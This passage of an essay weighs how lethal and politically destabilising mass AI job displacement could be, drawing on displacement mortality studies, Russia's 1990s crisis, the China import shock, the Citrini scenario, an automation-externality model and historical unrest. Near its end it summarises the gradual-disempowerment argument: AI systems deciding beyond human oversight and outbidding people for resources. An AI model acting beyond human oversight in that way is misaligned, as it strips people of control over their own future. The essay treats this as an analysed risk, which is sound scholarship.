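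Foster's near-term scenario would kill about 1.2 million people in this country. If 20 million people lost their jobs, the resulting deaths would reach 1.2 million in under two years at Brenner's rate, or in 50 years at the Pennsylvania rate.

Counting deaths per year makes job loss look milder than it is, because the harm is spread over decades. If all 10 million workers lost their jobs in mid-career and each lost 1.0 to 1.5 years of life, the total would be 10 to 15 million years. Victims of a pandemic that killed people of all ages at random would each lose about 40 years, so the pandemic would have to kill 250,000 to 375,000 people to match that total. That would be a serious disaster, but much smaller than the pandemic in the first section that killed 2 million.

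The financial loss is similar in size to the harm from the deaths. Workers who earned $50,000 and lost a quarter of it would be $12,500 a year poorer, or $125 billion for all 10 million. The 12,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $120 billion a year. Counting only lost pay would therefore leave out about half of the harm.

### Which of these rates would apply to AI

The 90,000 fewer deaths are the least likely to carry over to AI displacement. Recessions reduce pollution because factories make fewer goods and lorries make fewer deliveries. If AI replaced workers while output kept growing, the factories and lorries would keep running, and data centres would need more electricity. Fewer people would drive to work, but that would reduce pollution only a little. An analyst who subtracted 90,000 deaths from the death toll of AI displacement would be assuming that AI shrinks the economy.

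The harm to displaced workers is more likely to carry over, and it could be worse if they never work again. In the Pennsylvania data, displacement raised the death rate from 1987 onwards by roughly 13 to 15% among all the men, but only 7 to 9% among those who had earnings in the state in every year from 1980 to 1986. So part of the extra risk seems to come from displaced men who left the labour force for good, although the data can't separate them from men who moved to another state.

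Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age, however, had little or no lasting increase in mortality. They were more likely to have Social Security, a company pension and Medicare. If income and medical care matter more than the job itself, a country that provided both could prevent many of the deaths even if the jobs never came back. But this inference rests on one group of older men, and a 35-year-old with no prospect of a career may react differently from a 63-year-old who stops work two years early.

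AI would also displace different people. The Pennsylvania men were largely industrial workers, whereas language models threaten office jobs first. Office workers may have more savings, but they may also have higher salaries to lose. Larger earnings losses were associated with larger increases in mortality.

The size of the shock is the hardest thing to allow for. None of the US recessions in these studies raised unemployment by 10 percentage points, let alone kept it that high. Finkelstein and colleagues found no sign that larger local shocks affected mortality differently from smaller ones. But they also cite a study by David Cutler, Wei Huang and Adriana Lleras-Muney, covering almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which linked small recessions to lower mortality and large ones to higher mortality.

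Ruhm, in *Health Effects of Economic Crises*, reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. He tentatively found that severe national recessions reduced deaths about twice as much as the rise in unemployment alone would predict. The results may differ because a large recession in a poor country a century ago could cause hunger. If so, deaths depend more on whether the state and the food supply still work than on how many people are unemployed.

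### The post-Soviet mortality crisis

Russia in the early 1990s is the clearest modern case of deaths rising sharply during an economic collapse. Yearly deaths rose by about 40% between 1990 and 1994, from 1.7 million to 2.3 million, and male life expectancy fell by about six years to below 58. Estimates of Russia's excess deaths over the decade reach 2.5 million or more. In the hypothetical country, a 40% rise would mean 720,000 extra deaths a year, twice the number Brenner's rate gives for a 10-point rise in unemployment.

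Researchers disagree about the cause. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed rapid privatisation in a 2009 article in *The Lancet*. They compared post-communist countries and found that mass privatisation programmes, which transferred a large share of state firms to private owners within a couple of years, were associated with a rise of about 13% in deaths among working-age men. They suggested that privatisation raised deaths partly through unemployment. The association was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a trade union, church or other social organisation.

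John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied in the same journal a year later. They showed that the relationship disappeared under reasonable changes to the method, such as measuring privatisation differently or allowing time for it to affect health. When they compared regions within Russia, they found no evidence that privatisation had increased deaths in the early 1990s.

A third explanation is alcohol, which Mikhail Gorbachev's government sharply restricted from 1985 to 1988. Deaths fell during the campaign, and Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller argued in 2013 that its end explains a large share of the later surge. The extra deaths were mostly from alcohol-related causes and mostly among working-age men, who drank the most. If they are right, some of the men who died in the early 1990s would have died a few years earlier without the campaign.

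Privatisation and alcohol could both have contributed, since a man whose factory collapses may start drinking more. A 2017 study led by Aytalina Azarova compared Russian towns that depended on a single industry, and found that working-age men were about 13% more likely to die in the towns that privatised quickly. Even if rapid privatisation caused that whole difference, it would explain only part of a national increase of 40%.

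Unemployment itself does not match the timing of Russia's deaths well. Many Russian firms kept their workers but stopped paying them, so the unemployment rate was only about 8% in 1994, when deaths peaked. By 1998 it had reached about 13%, yet deaths had fallen by more than 10%. At Brenner's rate, they would have risen by 10% over those four years. Poland had much higher unemployment than Russia in the early 1990s, but its life expectancy soon began to improve.

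The Russian case is therefore a poor guide to what AI layoffs alone would do, because Russians also lived through the end of their state, the loss of their savings to inflation and a fall of roughly 40% in national output. It does show that an economic crisis in an industrialised country can coincide with millions of deaths, so an analyst can't dismiss tolls of that size as impossible. But anyone using it to forecast the effects of AI would have to explain why job losses would bring a comparable political and economic breakdown.

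### US regions hit by Chinese imports

The growth of Chinese imports after 1990 is closer to what AI might do, because particular workers lost their jobs for good while the national economy kept growing. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson's *The China Syndrome* (2013) compared local labour markets by how much of their employment was in industries that China was entering, such as furniture and toys. It used the growth of the same Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of a slump in American demand. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

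Economists had expected displaced workers to move away or change industries, but many did neither. Wages fell in the affected places and more people claimed disability and other benefits. In a 2021 follow-up, the three economists found that employment and incomes there were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in import competition had levelled off. (The same regions also changed how they voted.)

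The effects on health were worse than in an ordinary recession. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study by Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, who found that fatal drug overdoses among working-age people increased in counties that lost more jobs after the US liberalised trade with China. They also cite Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who found that mortality in these places rose among young men relative to young women.

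The 2007 to 2009 recession had the opposite effect. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, combined deaths from suicide, liver disease and drug poisoning were 1.4% lower from 2010 to 2016. One possible reason for the difference is that job losses from the import shock were more permanent. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who popularized the term "deaths of despair", attribute such deaths to disadvantage that builds up over many years rather than to a temporary fall in income. If they are right, permanent displacement by AI would resemble the import shock more than a recession, and the average recession would be the wrong basis for estimating deaths.

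The comparison has two limits. The import shock coincided with the opioid epidemic, and a laid-off worker is much more likely to die of an overdose where dangerous drugs are easy to get. Comparing counties also shows which places did worse than others, but not whether deaths rose in the country as a whole, since consumers everywhere gained from cheaper goods.

The import shock was also small compared with the job losses discussed in the AI debate. A common estimate is that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Scaled to the hypothetical country, that is roughly 1.5 million jobs over twelve years, or about 125,000 a year. If AI displaced 10 million workers there over twelve years, the shock would be nearly seven times as large, and unlike the import shock, it might leave few unaffected regions for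 people to move to.

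## Testing whether layoffs could cause an economic collapse

To cause deaths on the scale of Russia's in the early 1990s, AI layoffs would probably have to bring down the whole economy. The usual argument for how they could is a spiral:

1. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper.
2. The displaced workers spend less.
3. Sales fall across the economy, including at firms that laid off nobody.
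4. Those firms need to cut costs, AI is the cheapest way to do it, and the first step begins again.

The second and third steps happen in every recession, but AI would change the fourth. A factory that lays off staff in an ordinary recession also makes less, so it has to hire again when orders return. A firm that has replaced its staff with AI can meet the new orders without rehiring.

The spiral grows without limit only if each round reduces spending by at least as much as the last. Suppose a first wave of layoffs cuts spending in the hypothetical country by $30 billion. If firms respond with cost cuts that remove another $15 billion, then $7.5 billion and so on, the total approaches $60 billion and goes no higher. But steadily improving AI could cause another wave of layoffs every year, so even a spiral that fades could mean years of weak demand.

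### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version of the spiral is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a fictional memo dated June 2028. James van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, and the firm published it on 22 February 2026. They call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the opening, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces.

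By the date of the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. In this scenario, AI first brings record profits, then layoffs among office workers, then a fall in consumer spending that pushes firms to automate more (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). Citrini calls this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". It calls the extra output "ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods".

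In Citrini's scenario, spending falls further because the layoffs hit white-collar workers. Citrini puts these workers at half of US employment and about 75% of discretionary spending. If that is right, the average white-collar layoff threatens three times as much discretionary spending as the average layoff of another worker.

The recession then reaches lenders. People with excellent credit records lose the salaries they need to pay their mortgages, which endangers the $13 trillion mortgage market. Software companies owned by private equity funds default on their loans because their customers can now get AI to write the software instead.

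This would be a terrible recession, but "collapse" is a strong word for it. *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, gives the US unemployment rate then as 4.28%. A rise from there to 10.2% would be about six points, compared with 4.6 points in the 2007–2009 recession. In the hypothetical country, six million more people would be out of work. At the Pennsylvania rate, about 7,000 more people would die each year, far fewer than in a major pandemic.

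The day after the essay came out, the S&P 500 fell 1.04% and American Express, one of the companies the essay named, fell 7.2%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*. Shares in the delivery company DoorDash fell 6.6%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

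The essay was only part of the explanation. President Trump had just threatened to raise tariffs to 15%, and tensions with Iran were growing. Brady (2026), in *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*, reported that IBM's 13% fall, the most dramatic of the day, followed a separate announcement that Anthropic's coding tool could modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs on IBM machines. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, described the market as in "free fall", which is hard to reconcile with a 1% drop. Even if the essay caused the whole fall in the S&P 500, investors would only have needed to raise their estimated chance of a 38% crash by about three percentage points.

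### Why competing firms might automate too much

Citrini's essay doesn't explain why firms would keep destroying their own customers' incomes if they could see it happening. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer an answer. Their mathematical model has N identical firms, each of which chooses what share *a* of its jobs to automate. Automating one more job has three effects:

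- The firm saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- The firms together lose *l* in sales, because the displaced worker has less to spend.
- The firm pays an adjustment cost of *k* × *a*, which rises as it moves on to jobs that are harder to automate.

The firm keeps the whole saving, but it has only 1/N of the sector's sales and so bears only 1/N of the lost demand. It automates until one more job would bring no further gain:

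*s* − *l*/N − *ka* = 0, which gives *a* = (*s* − *l*/N)/*k*

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss:

*s* − *l* − *ka* = 0, which gives *a* = (*s* − *l*)/*k*

The difference between these two rates is *l*(1 − 1/N)/*k*, provided both lie between 0 and 100%. Economists call the loss that falls on the other firms an externality. A monopolist has no rivals to bear that loss, so the difference is zero when N is 1. The difference grows with the number of firms, contrary to the usual view that competition makes businesses behave better.

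Foresight doesn't help, because the other firms' choices do not appear in the first equation. A firm that holds back still loses the customers its rivals have laid off, and it also gives up the savings from automation. For the same reason, every firm that signed an agreement to limit automation would have an incentive to cheat.

In the paper's main example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost pay. At the hypothetical country's average wage of $50,000, AI costs $15,000, so the saving per worker, *s*, is $35,000. A displaced worker loses 70% of their pay, or $35,000, and would have spent half of that in the sector, so *l* is $17,500. With very many firms, *l*/N is close to zero, and competing firms automate at a rate of *s*/*k*, or $35,000/*k*. The best rate for them jointly is half that, or $17,500/*k*.

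The adjustment cost cancels out of that ratio, but it determines how many jobs are at stake. If *k* is $70,000, the results are as follows.

| | Best for the firms jointly | Chosen by many competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 25% | 50% |
| Workers' income compared with no automation | 82.5% | 65% |
| Change in yearly profit per original job | About $2,190 more | None |

At double the best rate, competition eliminates the entire gain in profit. The owners are no better off than if nobody had automated, and the workers have lost 35% of their income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess automation waste because both groups would prefer the lower rate.

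The factor of two depends on the assumptions, particularly that 30% of lost income gets replaced. Jacobson and colleagues studied displaced workers who got back about 75% of their earnings in the long run. With that figure, *l* falls to $6,250 and firms automate about 22% more than is best for them, not 100% more. The 30% figure might still be right for AI if AI also takes the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into.

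A more basic limit is that the model contains no spiral. Firms decide once how much to automate, and their sales don't affect that decision, so falling demand never triggers another round of layoffs. Output doesn't fall either. In the basic version, AI produces exactly as much as the workers did, and prices drop until customers buy all of it. The paper gives a good reason to expect more layoffs than businesses would choose if they decided together, but it doesn't show that those layoffs would cause an economic collapse.

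### Why a tax closes the gap and a basic income does not

A tax on each automated job can make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose as a result. The right tax in the model is *l*(1 − 1/N), which is close to $17,500 in the example. Automating a job then saves a firm $17,500 after tax instead of $35,000, and the firm stops automating at 25%, the rate that is best for all the firms together. With seven firms, each already bears a seventh of the loss, so the tax would be $15,000.

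A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, doesn't change the firm's choice. It raises sales by the same amount however many jobs the firm automates, so replacing a worker still saves $35,000. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either, because the option that earns the most before a 40% tax also earns the most after it. Benefits paid only to displaced workers narrow the gap, as would retraining that led to well-paid work, because each layoff then removes less spending.

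Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result is not a verdict on every kind of basic income. It certainly doesn't rule out using a basic income to prevent a collapse in demand. If 10 million workers lost their jobs on the example's assumptions, their combined income would fall by $350 billion a year. Paying $1,750 a year to each of the 200 million people in the country would replace that income. The replaced workers would not get their jobs back, and firms would still automate too much, but total sales would recover as long as the government didn't raise the money from people who would otherwise have spent it.

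So officials worried about a crash need a policy that supports spending, while those worried about excessive automation have a case for the tax. Even then, tax authorities would have to decide what counts as an automated job, although they could demand payroll and purchasing records that rival firms can't see. A country that acted alone might drive the automation abroad. And if governments already replaced most lost income, a tax set for the 30% case would discourage worthwhile automation.

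### Where the saved wages go

A collapse is most likely if we assume that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In reality, the $50,000 that a worker in the example no longer receives goes to others who can spend it, with $35,000 going to the firm's owners and $15,000 to the AI supplier, which has to pay for chips, electricity and builders. Demand falls only to the extent that these recipients spend or invest less than the worker did.

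In the paper's own extension, owners also spend. If they spend half of their profits in the sector, $17,500 of each $35,000 saving returns to it. That equals the worker's lost spending, so total sales no longer fall, before adjustment costs. Some excess automation remains because a firm still shares the effects of its decision with its rivals. With seven firms, each now bears a quarter of the loss instead of a seventh, which shrinks the gap by only an eighth.

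Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test whether falling wages would stop the process, since firms gain less from replacing cheaper workers. With seven firms and the example's other numbers, automation would remain profitable until wages fell from $50,000 to about $15,800, barely above the cost of the AI. That would stop the layoffs by making almost everyone poor, and the paper rightly doesn't count it as a solution.

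In another extension of the model, better AI widens the gap. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but because they all do this, none gains market share. However, prices fall as output rises, and the model doesn't adjust incomes for falling prices. The paper concedes that the model therefore understates the benefit to consumers and doesn't show that better AI leaves people worse off overall.

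They argue that their simplifications are conservative, because layoffs in one sector also reduce sales in others. Layoffs do have that effect, but owners who spend nothing in the sector that laid people off may spend a great deal in other sectors, which would raise sales there. A single-sector model can't show which effect is larger.

Frank Flight, who wrote the reply for Citadel Securities, makes the point about spending much more forcefully. Somebody buys every good that a country produces and sells, so if output rises while consumers buy less, then investment, government spending or net exports must be rising. Profits can be reinvested, paid out or taxed, so "ghost GDP" that nobody spends is a contradiction.

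This is a good objection to ghost GDP but a weaker one to the recession. The accounts also balanced during the Great Depression, when output and spending were both very low. Flight's identity rules out a boom in output alongside a collapse in total demand, but it doesn't guarantee the boom or protect workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a partial defence of Citrini based on the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The pause is a good precedent for growth that doesn't benefit workers, but a poor one for an economic collapse, because the economy kept growing throughout.

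The layoff trap also predicts that profits will eventually fall as firms lay off one another's customers. But in February 2026, as Lichtenberg notes, analysts at the Bank of America Institute found that profits were rising relative to wages. That looks more like Engels' pause than the trap. This evidence is early, though, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the trap would be visible.

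Flight also argues that several things would slow automation before it became extreme. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Automation also needs computing power, and if demand raises its price enough, people become cheaper than AI. In the example, the price would have to more than triple, from $15,000 to $50,000 per job, so how much this slows automation depends on how fast data-centre capacity grows.

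He concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. The crisis Citrini describes could happen without all of these conditions. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, when AI wasn't replacing workers. His reply also leaves out the mortgages in Citrini's account, which are the most plausible route from a modest number of layoffs to a general crisis. Lower prices help people buy groceries, but they don't reduce a debt fixed in dollars. If enough borrowers default, banks lend less to everyone else.

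### How governments and central banks could respond

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a simpler case in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He argues that the Citrini post has no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't check why the economy crashes in its scenario. He thinks the stock market's reaction looked like a wave of fear, since professional analysts of Visa and Mastercard must already have considered AI. In his view, an AI boom could crash the economy but probably won't, and if it does, "we know how to deal with it".

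The usual remedy is for central banks to cut interest rates and for governments to spend more or send people money. During the pandemic, US unemployment jumped from under 4% to almost 15% between February and April 2020, a much larger shock than Citrini's, yet household disposable income rose that spring because of government payments. So a rich country can replace lost incomes quickly if its government chooses to. But most of the workers who lost their jobs soon went back to them. If AI had permanently replaced those workers, the payments would have had to continue year after year.

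AI would make the response easier if it lowers costs and prices, because a central bank could then cut interest rates with less fear of inflation. Higher output would also give the government more to tax. Brady also points out that every consumer in a democracy has a vote, which gives politicians a strong reason to share the gains. Citrini's loop has "no natural brake" only if politicians don't share those gains.

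However, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns that governments have much less room to support their economies than in the past. As of late 2026, public debt is high, borrowing costs have risen, and energy prices are pushing inflation up again. Governments could still respond to a layoff crisis, but it would cost them more, and a recession might begin before AI had lowered prices enough to help.

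### If AI earns too little to repay its debts

The IMF and the Bank of England are more immediately concerned that AI may earn too little, or earn it too late. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres because they expect AI to earn enough to pay for them. If it doesn't earn enough in time, share prices would fall, some borrowers would default and the building boom would stop. People would then lose their jobs even if AI had not replaced any workers.

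Much of the money circulates among the same companies. For example, a chipmaker might buy shares in an AI developer that promises to spend the money on its chips. Vamvakidis and Wu report that 14 such deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The companies that made these promises committed about $450 billion more than they received, so they will need a lot of money from other customers or investors.

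These deals also concentrate the losses. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses expected sales while its shares in the developer lose value, and the debt behind the deal becomes harder to repay. Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that Jason Wu of the IMF had warned of a "triple whammy".

The borrowing is growing quickly. On 1 October, *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the Bank of England had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far that year. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) looked separately at hyperscalers, the technology firms that run the largest data centres. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected their AI-related bond sales to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds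 from companies with good credit ratings.

AI shares had already fallen sharply by then but still looked expensive, according to a Chinese-language summary of the same report, CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026). This doesn't mean that a crash is certain or even likely. In EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), Bailey says the risk would arise if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust in AI. He also credits AI investment with helping the British economy hold up better than expected, which means that losing that investment would hurt Britain.

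How bad would it be? Citadel Securities put US spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion a year, or 2% of national output. If that spending halved, output would fall by about 1% directly, before any effect on lenders or shareholders. (The loss would be smaller to the extent that the US imports the chips.)

Past crashes suggest that debt matters more than share prices. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value after the dot-com boom ended in 2000, a bigger fall than in Citrini's scenario, but unemployment peaked at only 6.3%. Unemployment reached 10% after the crash of 2007 to 2009, when mortgage losses crippled the banks. An AI crash would probably be more like the dot-com crash if shareholders took most of the losses, and more like the later one if lenders did. The IMF still judges global banks resilient overall, but in its severe stress scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets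 would end up below their required level of capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

An investment crash, unlike mass displacement, would slow down factories and building sites, so total deaths would be more likely to fall, as they did after 2007.

The two dangers mostly depend on opposite outcomes, because disappointing AI revenue makes a crash more likely and mass layoffs less likely, at least for a while. But they could happen together if AI works well and competition keeps it cheap. Britain's railway investors lost fortunes in the 1840s, but the trains still put stagecoaches out of business. Similarly, AI companies could replace millions of workers at prices too low to repay their lenders. The profits that Flight expects to support demand would then be much smaller, because most of the benefit would go to customers through lower prices. Households that had lost their salaries would still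 owe their mortgages to banks that were already losing money on data centres.

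## Testing whether job loss could cause political breakdown or permanent loss of power

Economies recover from crashes, even bad ones. For job loss to do damage as permanent as rogue AI could, it would have to change who holds power, and that change would have to outlast the recession. This might happen in two ways. People who have lost their work could bring down a government or a democracy. Or, without a revolt, governments and companies could slowly stop needing the public because AI does the work. There is decent historical evidence on the first, but the second rests mostly on argument because no country has been through it.

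### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In the early 19th century, threshing (beating grain loose from its husks) brought in up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income. Machines driven by horses or water then let one worker do the job of five or ten. Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

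Caprettini and Voth (*Rage against the Machines*, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without one and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison could mislead, since farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. The two economists therefore compared parishes by their soil instead. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay, so clay affected how many machines a parish had. But it had no obvious link to how angry the labourers were for other reasons. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots, although they had been no more riotous before 1830.

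By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, which is too many to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so they would account for about 0.4 riots per parish, but the average parish had only 0.31 riots from all causes. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one. If there were about nine machines for every recorded one, each machine caused roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

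The effect also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive. The results fit the worry that AI would cause more unrest than earlier machines if it also took the jobs people would have moved to.

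But the riots did not come close to bringing down the British state. About 86% of parishes had none. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Two years later, Parliament extended the vote in the Great Reform Act. Caprettini and Voth, citing other research, link the Act to the unrest.

### Banking crises, budget cuts and the far right

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the results of 827 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 banking crises. The far right's average share of the vote rose from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after. The paper's main estimate, which follows each country from the start of its recession, is a smaller increase of 30%, or roughly two percentage points from a base of 6%. The far left had no comparable gain.

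Governing also became harder, because majorities shrank and parliaments split among more parties. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), the three economists' summary of the research, adds that violent riots doubled and anti-government demonstrations almost tripled. Most of the political effects faded within ten years.

The most relevant finding for AI is that ordinary recessions had little or no effect on these outcomes, and even very deep recessions had much less effect if there was no banking crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a banking crisis as an inexcusable failure of policy and resent the bailouts. On this record, mass layoffs would be less dangerous politically than the mortgage defaults and bank rescues that might follow them.

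There are reasons not to rely on that too heavily. Voting patterns changed in US regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, even without a banking crisis, so permanent job losses may have effects that studies of recessions miss. Voters may also find AI layoffs as inexcusable as a bank failure, since they could see which companies profited.

Unemployment alone does not explain the Nazis' rise in Germany, the usual example of job loss leading to political breakdown. The party's share of the vote rose from just over 2% in 1928 to 38% in mid-1932, as the number of unemployed rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. But the United States also had very high unemployment without a comparable turn to extremists, and unemployed Germans were more likely to vote for the Communists or Social Democrats than for the Nazis.

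*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) instead studies the spending cuts and tax rises that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning imposed by emergency decree from 1930 to 1932. It uses results from about a thousand districts and a hundred cities in four elections. The national government set the cuts, but some places depended more than others on the spending that it cut, so the paper could compare places where the cuts differed for reasons other than local politics. It also compares neighbouring districts on either side of state borders, where budgets differed but the local economy was similar. Two of its co-authors, David Stuckler and Martin McKee, also wrote the disputed *Lancet* article on Russian privatisation.

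Places with more austerity gave the Nazis more votes, and each standard deviation of austerity was associated with a rise of a quarter to a half of a standard deviation in the Nazi vote share. Places where health spending fell further had more deaths and swung further to the Nazis. The party did well among people just above the poorest, who had more to lose from the cuts and tax rises.

This design explains why some districts swung further toward the Nazis than others, but it can't show how many votes the party would have won without austerity anywhere. It does suggest that a government's response to mass unemployment matters at least as much as the unemployment itself. That is worrying because the IMF warns that governments have little money to spare. The design also suggests monitoring office workers who fear losing their jobs, as well as those who have already lost them.

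### From unrest to collapse

All three studies measure riots or votes, and none examines a state that collapsed. In Germany, democracy ended but the state became stronger, which is why it was so deadly. If politics breaks down in a rich country, anarchy is probably less of a concern than a capable state run by people who would abuse its power.

As a crude estimate, counting Nazi Germany as one disaster among 103 banking crises gives a rate of about 1%. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, which would be 6 million people in the hypothetical country. A 1% chance of that is 60,000 expected deaths, the same number that job loss would cause among 10 million displaced workers over five years at the Pennsylvania rate. The estimate is very weak because it relies on a single case and attributes the whole war to a banking crisis, but it shows that a rare political disaster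 could outweigh the ordinary deaths from job loss.

The best evidence against a political breakdown is that rich democracies have been very stable. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If wealth itself protects democracy, AI should make democracies safer by making countries richer. But the protection may come from something that has so far accompanied wealth, such as a large class of educated workers whom the state can't do without, and AI could remove that.

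### The argument that people would lose their leverage

That possibility is the subject of two works from early 2025: Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*. They differ in emphasis but share most of an argument:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
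2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in nearly all productive roles.
3. Serving people then brings institutions less in return, and competition punishes those that keep doing it.
4. Votes, regulation and other tools that people still have grow weaker as wealth and influence move to whoever controls the AI.
5. People can't recover their position, because recovering it would take the leverage they have lost.

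The claim about dependence has good historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. They contrast this with the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income, taxes its citizens little and can ignore them. But dependence isn't the only reason that states treat people better than they used to. Drago and Laine also credit liberal ideas and greater wealth, and neither would disappear as soon as AI took over the work.

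*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) expresses the claim about substitution as a change in one equation. It describes the industrial economy as *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*), where output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*. Labour was scarce, so its value rose along with output, which has grown about twentyfold in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. With AGI and capable robots, the equation becomes *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. Because *L* and *M* are added together, each new machine competes with workers exactly as another worker would. Companies can also build machines much faster than the human workforce can grow.

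This model assumes perfect substitution, and how likely that is remains a matter of judgement. Drago and Laine quote the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

The hypothetical country shows how a government's incentives might shift. Its 100 million workers earn $5 trillion a year, and a 30% tax on that raises $1.5 trillion. If AI takes nine-tenths of the jobs and the saved wages become company profits taxed at the same rate, the government still collects $1.5 trillion. But $1.35 trillion of it now comes from companies and only $150 billion from workers. If a handful of companies earn most of those profits, a finance minister has more reason to fear losing one of them than a strike by everyone who still has a job.

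AI could also weaken a check on rulers that oil money leaves in place. An oil state still needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make such refusals less of a problem for rulers and could let them stop protests before they grew. In 1830, the government in England had to send troops and then chose to make concessions. A government with automated policing might see less need to concede.

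Drago and Laine disagree somewhat with Kulveit and colleagues about who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine mostly fear that it will go to the owners of AI. In their best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can rise. A worse case is a permanent aristocracy, and the worst is extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose control, as AI systems come to make decisions too fast and too complex for anyone to oversee. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI activity outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

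### Votes, pensions and oil money

People can lose their jobs without losing their political power, as long as elections still decide who governs. Retired people are the most familiar example. They do no paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because retirees vote in large numbers. Children, students and people with severe disabilities also receive a great deal from states that don't need their labour.

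However, pensioners live in a society where most other people work. Their children pay taxes and serve in the army, and today's workers expect to be pensioners themselves. The example shows that a minority can keep its influence without working, but not that a whole electorate could, especially if the government no longer relied on anyone's cooperation.

Property also offers protection, because people who own shares in AI companies would have an income and some influence even if nobody needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues respond with the writer Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a fair warning that owners can lose relative influence, but it gives little support to the more extreme scenario, because the aristocrats did not starve and many of their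 descendants are still rich.

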